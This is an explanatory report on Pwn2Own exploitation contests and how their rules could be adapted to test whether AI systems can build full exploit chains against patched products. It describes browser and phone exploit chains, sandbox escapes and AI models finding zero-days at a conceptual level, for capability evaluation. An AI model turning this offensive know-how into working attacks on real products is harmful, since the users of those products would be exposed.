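# Exploitation contests such as Pwn2Own as templates for testing AI on full exploit chains

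## Exploitation contests and full exploit chains

In an exploitation contest, security researchers compete for prize money by breaking into current commercial products, such as web browsers, phones and servers, in front of judges. Pwn2Own, the best-known contest, began in 2007. The security company Trend Micro now runs it through its Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys reports of security flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendors of the affected products. Contestants prepare their attacks in advance and run them on stage against fully updated products. If an attack works, ZDI pays for it and tells the vendor how it was done.

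The rules of these contests could also serve as a template for testing AI systems. Developers and governments want to know whether an AI system can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended product, and Pwn2Own has tested people on that task for almost two decades.

### Flaws, exploits and defences

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it behave in ways its makers did not intend. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make the target do what the attacker wants. A zero-day is a flaw that is unknown to the vendor and unpatched when an attacker uses it. An n-day is a flaw that someone has already published or patched, but that attackers can still use on systems without the update. The difference matters for testing because an n-day usually comes with a description and a patch to compare with the old code, and sometimes with a working exploit,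 while anyone who wants to exploit a zero-day has to find it first.

Many flaws involve memory corruption, in which the program reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to a piece of data, so hostile input can alter memory it should never reach. With a logic flaw, the program runs as written, without corrupting memory, but its logic is wrong. For example, it may accept a request from a website that it should have refused.

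Vendors have made memory corruption much harder to exploit. With non-executable memory (Data Execution Prevention, or DEP, on Windows), the processor will not run instructions from areas that hold only data, so an attacker cannot simply send instructions as input and have them run. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who wants to reuse code already in memory often needs another flaw that leaks an address.

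Two other defences limit the harm once an attacker has got through. A sandbox is a restricted process in which a program runs content it does not trust. Browsers handle web pages in a process called the renderer, which has very few rights and must request anything else, such as access to a file, from a more privileged browser process. An attacker who controls the renderer must therefore break out of it (a sandbox escape) before they can read the user's documents. Kernel separation protects the core of the operating system, the kernel, by letting ordinary programs reach it only through a fixed set of calls. Turning an ordinary account or process into one with administrator or kernel rights is called privilege escalation.

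Because of these layers, compromising a modern browser or phone usually takes several exploits. In the conference talk *In Origin We Trust*, Orange Tsai (2026) describes the usual sequence for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge are based. The attacker starts with a memory-corruption flaw in the component that runs a page's scripts or the one that lays out the page. A second exploit escapes a sandbox inside the script engine and takes over the renderer. A third breaks out of the renderer by attacking either the kernel or the channel through which the browser's processes exchange messages. Together, these exploits form a full chain, in which a single action, such as opening a web page, leads to control outside every protective barrier. The exploits must all work on the same machine and in the right order, and a patch for any one of them can break the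 chain.

### Pwn2Own from 2007 to 2026

According to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own*, the contest began at the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, with prizes of $10,000. "Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a machine, and early winners got to keep the computer they had broken into. The contest stayed small for a long time. Gorenc (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of Pwn2Own Toronto 2022*, recalled that the 2017 contest was the largest up to then with 13 entries, while Toronto in 2022 had 66. An entry is one registered exploit against one named target. There are now three events a year, one of them for cars and their chargers.

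The 2026 Berlin event ran from 14 to 16 May. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed 31 targets in ten categories. Six categories covered browsers, office applications, servers, operating systems, containers and virtual machines. The other four covered AI products, including coding agents and programs that run language models on a user's own computer. Contestants demonstrated 47 zero-days and earned $1,298,250, according to TrendAI, the brand under which Trend Micro now runs ZDI. The 2025 figures were 28 zero-days and $1,078,750. One of the more consequential results in 2026 was an attack on VMware ESXi, software that keeps several virtual machines apart on one physical computer. A contestant from STARLabs SG started inside one virtual machine, took over ESXi and from there ran code in a second virtual machine.

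The Ireland event followed in Cork from 6 to 9 October. It grew out of a phone-only contest, and phones were still its main focus, alongside smart-home devices, health devices, printers, messaging and two AI categories (Childs, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026). Contestants demonstrated 98 zero-days and earned $1,262,000 (Gibson, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, 2026), up from 73 zero-days and $1,024,750 in 2025 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, 2025). Three teams broke into Google's Pixel 10 phone remotely (Jungco, *Pixel 10 Hacked 3 Times at Pwn2Own Ireland Despite Patches*, 2026), and together they earned $560,000 of the 2026 prize money (Kovacs, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, 2026).

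The number of zero-days rose by about two thirds in Berlin and by a third in Ireland within a year. These increases are an imprecise measure of how much attackers have improved, because ZDI changed the target lists between the years and had to turn people away in Berlin for lack of room. The totals also count flaws rather than entries, so a long chain adds more than a short one.

Even teams that arrive with an exploit they believe in do not always succeed. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the result of each of the 22 entries on the first day in Berlin. Thirteen succeeded outright, three failed to work in the time allowed, and contestants withdrew another three. The remaining three were collisions, meaning the exploit worked but used a flaw already known to the vendor, the organiser or an earlier contestant. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, counted eight failed attempts over all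 three days, including attacks on the Safari and Firefox browsers.

### One entry from registration to disclosure

Microsoft Edge was the only browser exploited in Berlin. Tsai, the principal researcher at the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE, made the winning entry.

Zero Day Initiative's rules for Pwn2Own Berlin required contestants to register by e-mail, answer a questionnaire and fill in a form for each target. They could enter each target only once. For Edge, they also had to choose how far the exploit would go: control of the renderer alone, a sandbox escape through a flaw in the Windows kernel, or a sandbox escape through a flaw in the browser itself. The last option carried the highest prize.

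ZDI vets entries before the contest. In *What to Expect when Exploiting*, a guide for contestants, Childs (2022) explained that the organisers ask how the exploit will show that it has worked and whether it depends on any user action. He also advised contestants to check the software versions when they arrive, because vendors have been known to issue last-moment patches, which can make a zero-day useless. A random draw then decides the order of attempts, and later winners on the same target receive less money.

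Tsai's entry succeeded on 14 May. The rules for browsers required a web server on the contestant's laptop and a copy of Edge in its default configuration, on a fully patched Windows 11. The user could do nothing to help beyond the action that started the attempt, which had to finish within ten minutes. Childs recorded a sandbox escape that combined four logic flaws, for which ZDI paid $175,000.

After a successful attempt, the contestant must immediately hand over the working exploit and a white paper that explains every flaw and the order in which the exploit uses them. ZDI passes these to the vendor, which has 90 days to issue a patch before ZDI publishes the technical details. Microsoft issued its patch within 24 hours of disclosure, according to DEVCORE's *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026), a press release dated 20 May. ZDI's advisories give the same date for the report to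 Microsoft, presumably because they record a formal filing made after Microsoft had received the details at the contest.

ZDI published advisories on three of the four flaws on 4 June, three weeks after the demonstration:

- Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft Edge Origin Validation Error Security Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) concerns a sign-in feature that works across a user's devices. Edge did not check properly which website the content came from. On the standard ten-point severity scale the flaw scored only 4.3.
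- Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft Edge Navigation Handling Universal Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability* (2026) concerns the way Edge moves from one page to another. An attacker could run a script as if it belonged to a different website.
- Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Edge Feedback Log File Handling Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) concerns the log files that accompany user feedback. Edge did not check a file path before using it, and in combination with other flaws this allowed an attacker to run code with the rights of the logged-in user.

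The advisories describe each flaw separately and do not give the order of the chain, but Tsai's summary of the talk describes the general approach. He and his colleagues looked for logic errors rather than memory corruption in the privileged browser process, moving from one trusted part of the browser to the next. They found about 20 such flaws and combined them into three attacks, including the Edge chain. Tsai writes that some of the individual flaws "look unexploitable, even like features".

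This route was unusual. In *Cutting Edge Microsoft Browser Security From People Who Owned It*, Ding (2018) counted six memory-corruption flaws and two logic flaws in the sandbox escapes shown against pre-Chromium Edge at Pwn2Own from 2016 to 2018. The 2026 chain corrupted no memory, so DEP and ASLR gave no protection against it. It also skipped the usual first step of taking over the renderer. The entry won because the rules specify an outcome, code running outside the sandbox, and let the contestant choose the route. A test with one exercise for each usual stage could not have accommodated this chain. Nor would anyone have guessed the chain's value from a flaw with a severity score of 4.3.

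### How two stages join

Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has documented a chain against the Pixel 10 that has only two links and is easier to follow. The first is a memory-corruption flaw in a Dolby audio decoder. It is zero-click, meaning the phone processes the hostile audio without any action by its owner. The exploit gives the attacker control of the process that decodes media, but that process is restricted and can do little to the rest of the phone.

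The second link has to start from inside that restricted process. Project Zero found that the process could communicate with the driver for the phone's video-decoding chip, and drivers of this kind run as part of the kernel. The driver did not limit how much memory a program could reach through it, and that memory included the kernel's. An attacker who controlled the media process could therefore take over the kernel as well.

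A flaw in another driver, however serious, would have been useless here if the media process could not access that driver. Project Zero ran into this problem when adapting its two-link Pixel 9 chain to the Pixel 10. The audio exploit needed only fairly modest changes, but the second exploit did not carry over because the Pixel 10 lacks the driver it attacked. The researchers therefore needed a new flaw that they could reach from the same starting point. Two of them found one in two hours, and writing the exploit took less than a day. That is very little work for the step that gives control of a phone, and Project Zero was blunt about the quality of the driver that contained the flaw.

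An Android update fixed the audio flaw in January 2026, and Google patched the driver in February, 71 days after Project Zero's report. The published chain works only on phones with software from December 2025 or earlier. The Pixel 10 at the Cork contest in October had every available update installed, so the three successful teams needed different exploits.

### The whole chain as a test

Most security tests for AI systems are less demanding than this. A typical test isolates one stage, for example by giving the system a program with a known flaw and asking for an exploit, or it uses n-days throughout. Such tests are practical because the testers know that a solution exists, can repeat the run many times at moderate cost, and do not end up with a dangerous new exploit. But results for single stages do not give a result for the whole chain. If an AI system succeeded at each of three stages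 in 80% of its runs, and the stages were independent, it would complete all three in only about half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In practice the stages are not independent, as the Pixel case shows, and part of the work is finding a second flaw that fits the first. With n-days, testers also may not know whether the system worked out the exploit or had seen it described in its training data.

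A contest removes much of this uncertainty. Entrants must demonstrate the whole chain against a current product, and the organiser and the vendor both check whether the flaws are new. The rules are public, and skilled people have competed under earlier versions of them for years, so AI results can be compared with theirs. ZDI wrote the rules for people who prepare in private and arrive with a finished exploit. Although they seem to provide a ready-made test for the highest level of hacking ability, it is an open question how much each rule still measures when an AI system has done the preparing.

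## Fully patched targets and previously unknown flaws

ZDI makes its contests difficult mainly by requiring targets to be up to date and flaws to be new. Zero Day Initiative's rules for Berlin set these conditions:

- Each target runs on the latest, fully patched version of its operating system. ZDI gives contestants the exact version of the target product during registration.
- ZDI installs the target in its default configuration, although it may allow another configuration that is normal for the product.
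- The exploit must defeat the target's protections, including DEP, ASLR and any sandbox, unless the category makes an exception.
- The flaws must be unpublished and unknown to both the vendor and ZDI.
- Contestants may use a given flaw only once across all categories.
- If a flaw turns out to be known, ZDI may still accept the entry and pay less for it.

The rules specify the latest version only for the operating system, but in practice contestants' exploits also have to work against recent updates to the product itself, as several Firefox entrants discovered in May.

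### Collisions

An exploit for a flaw the vendor has already patched will fail on an up-to-date machine, so most collisions involve flaws that are known but not yet fixed. One known flaw is enough to reduce the prize for a whole chain. Childs reported that in Berlin the team Out Of Bounds earned $28,000 instead of $40,000 for an attack on Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, because one flaw in the chain was not new.

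The novelty rule generally requires new flaws, not new methods, so contestants can exploit a new flaw with a familiar technique. The one exception is a known side-channel attack on the processor, in which the attacker infers secret data from physical effects such as timing. ZDI treats that part of an entry as a known flaw.

A collision earns a reduced prize, but in an AI test it can show the same ability as a full win. If only the vendor knew about the flaw, the AI system cannot have read about it, but if the flaw was already public, the system may have copied the idea. Testers should therefore record whether the flaw was public, and since when, rather than count every collision as half a success.

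Luck also affects the results. Four teams attacked Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and ZDI judged all four entries to be collisions. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), a review by a researcher who helped with the disclosures, describes the teams' flaws as similar. In two cases an earlier contestant had already used the flaw, which the review attributes to "the luck of the draw". AI entrants could collide more often, because several copies of one model, or different models with similar training, may well find the same flaw. The random draw would then decide which of them gets the clean win.

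### What an AI test gains

If nobody has published a flaw, a language model cannot have learned about it from public training data. Tests that use published flaws lack this assurance. For example, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit for a Firefox flaw that Mozilla has since patched. A model trained after March 2026 may have learned from that explanation.

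The assurance is limited because new flaws often resemble old ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a system that extracts patterns from published flaws and looks for similar mistakes in other programs. Trail of Bits, the security company that built it, found AI models especially effective at this. Finding these variants takes skill, and they are just as useful to an attacker, but finding them does not show that the model can discover a new kind of flaw.

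The novelty rule also has a gap when the entrant is an AI developer. ZDI checks whether a flaw is known to the vendor or to ZDI, but not whether the developer had already recorded it. OpenAI and Trail of Bits identified hundreds of security issues in open-source projects, many of which they had not publicly disclosed as of June. A developer with a similar stock could train its next model on records of the earlier searches. The model would then have seen flaws that still count as new under the contest rules. An AI test would need the developer to declare that it had kept such records out of the training data.

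Targets run with default settings, so contestants face the same defences that real users have. Microsoft Office runs with Protected View, which opens risky documents with restricted rights. Coding agents keep their sandboxes, and contestants may not use the modes that switch off permission prompts. On Windows, the attacker's code must end up with at least the rights of an ordinary user's program. The main exception is the renderer-only option for browsers. All three Firefox entries on the final Berlin schedule chose this option, so even a success would not have demonstrated a full chain.

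Contestants also get no hint about where to look and no promise that a usable flaw exists. The search can be very large. OpenAI puts the Linux kernel, part of one of the Berlin targets, at more than 30 million lines of code. Much of the work is discarding false leads. Contestants who used coding agents to search for flaws told Trend Micro that a high proportion of the flaws the agents reported were not real. A test that starts from a confirmed flaw leaves out all of this work.

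ZDI narrows some targets. In the virtual-machine category, for instance, it excludes optional components such as 3D acceleration. If anything, this makes the task harder, because it leaves fewer possible routes of attack.

### What an AI test loses

After a successful entry, the vendor learns of the flaw and patches it, so the same problem can't be used again. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025) reports that the company released new versions of Firefox the same day ZDI announced the second of two exploits. A year earlier, Mozilla had taken 21 hours to release a fix.

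ZDI then publishes details of the flaw in an advisory, and vendors sometimes release more. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, for example, made public a sample of the company's internal reports on recently fixed flaws. Testers can keep a copy of the vulnerable version, but its flaw is now an n-day, so they need a different flaw to test the next model on a zero-day.

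The difficulty of that problem will differ too. Mozilla (2026) released Firefox 150 on 21 April. According to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), the release fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with the help of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. Mozilla published more security fixes on 7 May, the day registration for Berlin closed, and again on 12 May. Firefox 151 followed on 19 May, three days after the contest, and fixed more flaws.

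Nobody knows how much harder these updates made Firefox to attack, since that depends on how many usable flaws remained. Comparisons between models tested at different times are therefore unreliable. If one model fails against Firefox in March and its successor succeeds in June, the successor may be more capable, or Mozilla may have introduced an easier flaw in the meantime. A better model could also do worse than its predecessor because defenders had used AI to remove the flaws it would have found. Developers now fix some flaws within days of introducing them, including three of the five exploitable flaws that OpenAI reported in Chrome's script engine.

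The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) also changed its rules between contests, so a team's results on Claude Code in Berlin in May and in Cork in October would not measure quite the same thing. The Cork rules were stricter. Contestants could no longer win by abusing an intended feature of the development tools that the agent relies on, and instead needed a separate flaw in the agent itself. ZDI also dropped the option of attacking the agent on a Mac.

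### The Firefox update before Berlin

Updates can also break an entry after the contestant has finished it. On 12 May, two days before the Berlin contest, Mozilla released Firefox 150.0.3 with fixes for five flaws. Mozilla (2026) rated all five high impact and credited four of them, including a sandbox escape, to a researcher known as ggwhyp. The fifth, CVE-2026-8390, is a memory-corruption flaw in the part of Firefox that runs WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs in web pages. Mozilla credited it to Bill Demirkapi and OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities.

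OpenAI and ZDI explain the Firefox withdrawals in Berlin differently. OpenAI says that its model GPT-5.5 found CVE-2026-8390 during safety evaluations, and that the patch prompted five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. In Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), ZDI's Dustin Childs attributes the problem to a fix for work by the researcher Ggwhyp. ZDI had rejected Ggwhyp's full-chain Firefox entry because it had received more entries than it could schedule. Ggwhyp then reported the work to Mozilla, and Childs said that the resulting fix knocked out other Firefox entries.

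Both explanations lead to the same update, and each may be right about some of the entries. Public evidence directly connects only one named entry to one of the five flaws. In *FFFFirefox*, Ben Koo (kiddo-pwn) states that the exploit built for the contest used CVE-2026-8390. The exploit still worked after what Koo describes as 423 security fixes in April, but stopped working with version 150.0.3. OpenAI's account is therefore correct for this entry.

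OpenAI's total is also plausible. The schedule that Childs published on 13 May, the day after the update, listed only three Firefox entries, so if six teams had registered, three had already dropped out. On the first day of the contest, Childs recorded that Koo and Yoseop Kim had withdrawn, which would make five withdrawals. The remaining team, from Viettel Cyber Security, could not get its exploit to work in time on 15 May.

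These numbers do not show that CVE-2026-8390 caused all five withdrawals. That would require five teams to have depended on the same flaw, in which case four of them would have had a bug collision anyway. It seems more likely that the update fixed different flaws used in different entries, or that some teams withdrew for other reasons. ZDI gave no reason for Koo's or Kim's withdrawal, and Trend Micro declined to speculate about why the event had more withdrawals than expected.

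Koo says the exploit worked on an up-to-date Firefox until two days before the event, but the official record shows only a withdrawal. An AI system that had written the same exploit would also be recorded as a withdrawal, as would one that had produced nothing. Testers should therefore record the last version on which an exploit worked, as well as the result on the day.

The case also shows that an AI developer can change the difficulty of a contest without entering it. OpenAI was right to report the flaw, since users were at risk. But if a developer competes while its models are finding flaws for vendors to fix, it may unintentionally eliminate other teams' entries. The organiser would need to know about such reports to interpret the results.

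### Targets that change quickly

Frequent updates make preparation riskier. Trend Micro gives the example of Ollama, whose developers update it so often that a contestant may spend weeks on an exploit and then find that it fails on the latest version. The review therefore describes such products as less suitable targets.

Updates are especially likely to break long chains. Suppose that each update has a 5% chance of removing any given flaw, and that these chances are independent. An exploit that needs one flaw would have an 81% chance of surviving four updates (0.95⁴), while a chain that needs four flaws would have only a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶). Updates therefore put the full chains that the test is supposed to measure at a disadvantage, even if the teams that built them are equally skilled.

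Frequent updates also favour entrants who work quickly. A team that needs two months to build an exploit has to start on an early version and hope that updates don't fix the flaws it uses, while an AI system that can build one in a day could wait for the final version. Speed is worth measuring because real attackers would benefit from it too, but a single contest result does not distinguish speed from the ability to build a difficult exploit at all.

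### Live, frozen and old versions

Testers adapting the contest have three main options for the target version. They can use the version current on the day of the test, as Pwn2Own does. They can freeze the target at the version current on an announced date. Or they can use an old version with known flaws.

| Target version | What testers can repeat | What can leak | What they can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
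| Live current version | The procedure, but not the same problem | Little before the attempt; the full solution after disclosure | Models tested at the same time on the same version |
| Version frozen on an announced date | The same problem, while its flaws remain unpublished | Patches and advisories issued after the freeze | Several models, with several runs each, over a short period |
| Old version with known flaws | The same problem, indefinitely | Descriptions, patches and sometimes complete exploits | Any number of models, provided none has seen the answers |

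Only the live version shows directly that people using the product today are at risk. It can also support a fair comparison between two models, but only if both finish before anyone reports a flaw that either one found. Users remain exposed until the flaws are reported, so testers could justify only a short delay.

A freeze protects entrants from late patches. If ZDI had frozen Firefox when registration closed on 7 May, Koo could have demonstrated the exploit in Berlin. But each later patch reveals information about the flaws it fixes. Mozilla's advisory of 12 May names the affected component and the type of most of the flaws, and because Firefox is open source, anyone can compare the code before and after the fix. An AI system with internet access could use that information to attack the frozen version. Testers would have to cut off its access on the freeze date, or require entrants to deposit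 a sealed copy of the exploit before any relevant patch appeared. They could also rerun each successful exploit on the current version to check whether it still posed a threat.

Old versions allow much more precise measurement. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for approved security work, on two sets of known flaws. In CyberGym, where the task is to reproduce a flaw, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and the variant 85.6%. In ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit that runs unauthorised code, they scored 25.95% and 39.5%.

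A contest could not reliably detect even the larger of these differences. ZDI limited each contestant in Cork to five entries. If the two models each made five independent entries at their ExploitGym success rates, the weaker model would match or beat the stronger one about 45% of the time.

More precise scores can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as both more capable and more permissive, so part of its lead may come from refusing fewer tasks. Models may also have seen the tested flaws in their training data. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing flaws that became public only after a model's training ended, but they then need a new selection for each new model, and scores from different selections are not directly comparable.

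## The attempt window and what it measures

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) rules for Berlin give a contestant up to three attempts on stage to make the exploit work. Each attempt is a timed run of the entry on the contest machine and may last up to ten minutes. All three must finish within thirty minutes, not counting the time needed to set up the target. The Cork rules set the same limits. ZDI can extend the time, for example if a network fails through no fault of the contestant.

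The exploit has to run without human help. The contestant launches it with a single command and may not touch it again until it is time to show the judges that it worked. One example of a forbidden step in the rules is copying an administrator's password, revealed by the first stage of an exploit, by hand into the command that starts the second stage. Any such step counts as a failed attempt unless ZDI agreed to it beforehand. The exploit also may not depend on the user dismissing a warning, restarting the machine or logging in again.

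A few categories need looser wording. An attack on a coding agent may take several exchanges with the agent, since that is how people use these products. Under Zero Day Initiative's rules for the Cork contest, a WhatsApp attack could count as "one-click" even if it needed more than one tap, provided the taps amounted to one logical action, such as opening a file and dismissing the resulting warning.

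After a failed attempt, the contestant must stop all the exploit's programs and may then repair it. Repairs use up the same thirty minutes.

The attempt window tests how reliable and automatic a finished exploit is. It doesn't measure how long the exploit took to write, because one that took a year gets the same half hour as one that took a day.

An AI test could adopt the ban on human interaction almost unchanged, but testers would have to decide how to treat a language model that runs during the attempt, a question that hardly arises with human contestants. The model could read the output of the first stage and start the second. This is the same work as copying the password by hand, but it could all happen inside a program that the contestant launched with one command. An exploit that needs a capable model to steer it is a different product from a fixed program that anyone can run, so testers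 should report which one the judges saw.

### The arithmetic of three attempts

If the three attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all three fail with probability (1 − p)³. The entry succeeds if any attempt does, so its probability of success is 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the entry succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 88% |
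| 63% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% |

With three attempts allowed, an exploit that fails more than two times in three can still win about two contests in three. This helps long chains in particular. A chain whose three stages each work 80% of the time succeeds in 51% of single attempts, but in 88% of entries with three attempts. To reach 95% with three attempts, each stage has to work about 86% of the time, compared with 98% if only one attempt is allowed.

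The value of p applies to the whole ten minutes, not to a single try. Some targets, such as a server program that restarts itself after a crash, let the exploit try again automatically. If each try takes a minute and works 10% of the time, at least one of ten tries will succeed about 65% of the time. A crashed browser doesn't allow this, because its user has to reopen it and may not. The same p can therefore describe a reliable exploit or an unreliable one that gets many tries.

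A single entry provides very little information about p, the exploit's chance of success on each attempt. An exploit with p = 0.3 and one with p = 0.63 will most likely both win, and the record will look the same. Testers who want to know how reliable an exploit is can run it many times on copies of the target machine. A hundred runs would be enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points.

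How much reliability matters depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same exploit to thousands of people can accept a low success rate, but an attacker with a single, well-guarded target may get only one try, because a crash can alert the defenders. For that attacker, p is the relevant number, and the three-attempt result overstates the chance of success.

### Why attempts may not be independent

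The formula works best when success depends on chance, such as how the target arranges its memory on that run. But many failures have a cause that persists across attempts. If the exploit does not fit the installed version, or relies on a setting that the contest machine lacks, it will fail all three times. Suppose an exploit has a 50% chance of fitting the machine and, if it fits, succeeds in 60% of attempts. A single attempt then succeeds 30% of the time, as in the second row of the table, but the entry succeeds 47% of the time rather than the 66% given by the formula.

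Extra attempts add little when an exploit relies on logic flaws. Such an exploit, like Tsai's Edge chain, corrupts no memory and depends less on chance, so it tends to work every time or not at all.

Repairs have the opposite effect, since a contestant may learn something from the first failure that makes the second attempt more likely to succeed. But three full attempts fill the half hour, so time spent on repairs leaves less time for attempts. Suppose a contestant's first attempt fails after the full ten minutes. Using both remaining attempts gives a 51% chance of success at p = 0.3. Spending ten minutes on repairs and then making one more attempt is better only if the repairs raise p above 0.51. If the first attempt fails within seconds, the contestant has more time for both repairs and further attempts.

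Ten minutes is enough for a person to correct a small mistake. An AI system that writes code much faster might rebuild a whole stage in that time, and the window would then start to measure development speed. Testers should specify whether the model is available between attempts and keep the version of the exploit used in each one.

### Results in Berlin and Cork

The daily results that Childs posted from Berlin cover 49 entries over three days. The entries are grouped below by type of target. The collisions include three entries in which only some of the flaws were already known.

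| Type of target | Entries | Clean successes | Collisions | Failures | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Virtual machines | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Servers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operating systems (privilege escalation) | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI databases | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coding agents | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Programs for running language models locally | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
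| NVIDIA products | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **49** | **26** | **10** | **8** | **5** |

Contestants attempted 44 of these entries, and 36 worked on stage, or 82%. That figure includes the collisions, since those exploits ran as intended.

The success rate varied widely by target. Among browsers, servers and virtual machines, four of eight attempted entries worked, compared with 32 of 36 among all other targets. Eight entries are too few for a precise rate, but a lower rate for this group is plausible because vendors have been hardening browsers against this kind of attack for many years. Short exploits also account for much of the high overall rate. Nine of the ten attempted privilege-escalation entries worked, but these cover only one stage of a full chain. In the browser category, only Tsai's entry aimed for a full chain. The other five, against Firefox and Safari, aimed only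 for control of the renderer, and none succeeded.

Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Two* (2026) attributed the failures to live conditions and strict timing, which it said made reliable exploitation difficult even for well-prepared teams. That may be right, but the official results neither confirm nor contradict it, because ZDI uses the same sentence for every failure, saying that the contestant could not get the exploit working within the time allotted. That sentence could describe an exploit that needed one more minute or one that would never have worked.

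A failure is also better evidence about the entry than about the product. In five of the eight cases, another contestant broke the same product at the same event. Childs recorded a failure against Microsoft SharePoint on the second day, and a member of DEVCORE exploited it on the third. Childs also reported that one team failed against VMware ESXi on the same day that another succeeded. Only Safari, Firefox and Oracle's AI database had no successful attacks in Berlin, and the Oracle product had faced just one entry. Five months later in Cork, a team from VinSOC broke into the Oracle product with five zero-days, according to *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026).

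The headline totals from Cork do not give a success rate. Childs announced more than 60 entries, and 21 took place on the first day. Muncaster names seven successes from that day, and Childs recorded a failure against a Brother printer, but eight outcomes out of 21 are too few to compare with Berlin.

Failure rates seem to vary considerably between events. Childs reported no failures among 17 entries on the first day of the 2025 contest in Ireland. If each entry had carried Berlin's 18% risk of failing, the chance of a day without failures would have been about 3%. This is weak evidence, because anyone who looks through enough contest days will find an unusually good one. Still, a single success rate for "Pwn2Own contestants" would be a poor benchmark for an AI system, because it depends so heavily on the products and teams involved.

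### What the tally leaves out

Most importantly, the 82% figure leaves out everyone who looked for an exploit and didn't find one. Contestants register once they have an exploit or expect to have one soon. The figure therefore measures how often an exploit worked when its makers were confident enough to try it in public. It is not comparable to the result of an AI system that testers told to break into a given product. The comparable human figure would be the share of skilled teams that set out to attack that product and produced a working exploit, which nobody publishes.

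Entries that never made the published schedule are also missing, including those that ZDI had no room for and, if OpenAI's count is right, three of the six registered against Firefox. ZDI was stricter about who could compete in Cork. Contestants generally had to have already earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, with up to ten exceptions, and registration would close at 80 entries. This probably made the field more experienced than Berlin's, so a higher success rate in Cork would not by itself show that the products had become easier to attack.

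Under the scoring rules, a contestant who withdraws after the contest has begun loses half the ranking points the entry was worth, while one whose entry fails loses none. Contestants therefore have a reason to try exploits they doubt will work, and some failures may be entries that they expected to fail and would otherwise have withdrawn.

The daily results do not give the number of attempts each entry used, so p cannot be calculated from them. If all 44 attempted entries had been equally reliable and their attempts independent, a success rate of 82% would imply a p of about 0.43. But the same rate would result if 36 of the exploits worked every time and the other eight never did. An AI test could distinguish these cases without running more attempts by recording the outcome and duration of each one.

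### Unlimited time to prepare

Contestants have a strict time limit on stage, but they can prepare for as long as they like. Childs announced the Berlin targets on 12 March 2026, 63 days before the contest, and the Cork targets on 21 July, 77 days before. Contestants can start even earlier. Browsers, Exchange and ESXi had all been targets in earlier years, so a team could reasonably expect them to return. Several AI products attacked in Berlin were on the list again in Cork, so anyone who failed in May had almost five months to improve.

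The rules do not require contestants to report how they used this time. Even in their white papers, winners do not have to state how many people worked on an exploit, for how long or at what cost. This makes sense for ZDI's purposes, because a vendor needs the same patch whether the exploit took a weekend or a year.

The omission is serious for an AI test. Two working chains against the same browser would look identical on stage even if one developer had run its model unsupervised for a day and the other had spent six months, a large computing budget and the time of ten specialists.

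### A development budget

An AI test therefore also needs to limit the calendar days, computing cost and hours of human work that go into making the exploit. It has to limit all three because entrants can make up for a limit on one by using more of another. A developer could run a thousand copies of its model in parallel if only days were limited, or have an expert rule out false leads before spending money to run the model on them if only computing cost were limited.

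Contestants do not report what they spend, so contest records cannot show how success depends on this budget, but the effect could be large. Suppose each run of an AI system independently has a 1% chance of producing a working exploit chain. The chance of at least one working chain would be about 10% in ten runs, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. At an assumed $1,000 a run, raising the budget from $10,000 to $300,000 would raise the same system's chance of success from about 10% to 95%.

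Paying for more runs works unusually well for exploits because developers can test each one on their own copy of the target and keep only those that work. It helps much less on tasks where success is hard to recognise, because one good answer among a hundred is hard to pick out.

The benefit of more attempts can also stop abruptly. If the model cannot complete a necessary stage, such as escaping the sandbox, every run will fail there and more runs won't help. Against a live target, extra calendar time can even reduce the chance of success, because the target receives more updates.

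For these reasons, a result at a single budget can mislead, especially in a comparison. If one system breaks 30% of the targets at $1,000 per target and 35% at $100,000, while another breaks 10% and 60%, the first is better on the small budget and the second on the large one. Testers could report success at several spending levels without repeating the whole test. If they log the cost and time at which each working exploit first appeared, they can work out the results for every smaller budget afterwards. This works only if the system does not know its total budget or does not plan around it. A system that expects to have two months may sensibly spend the first week reading code and produce no exploits, even if it could have produced some had it been given only a week.

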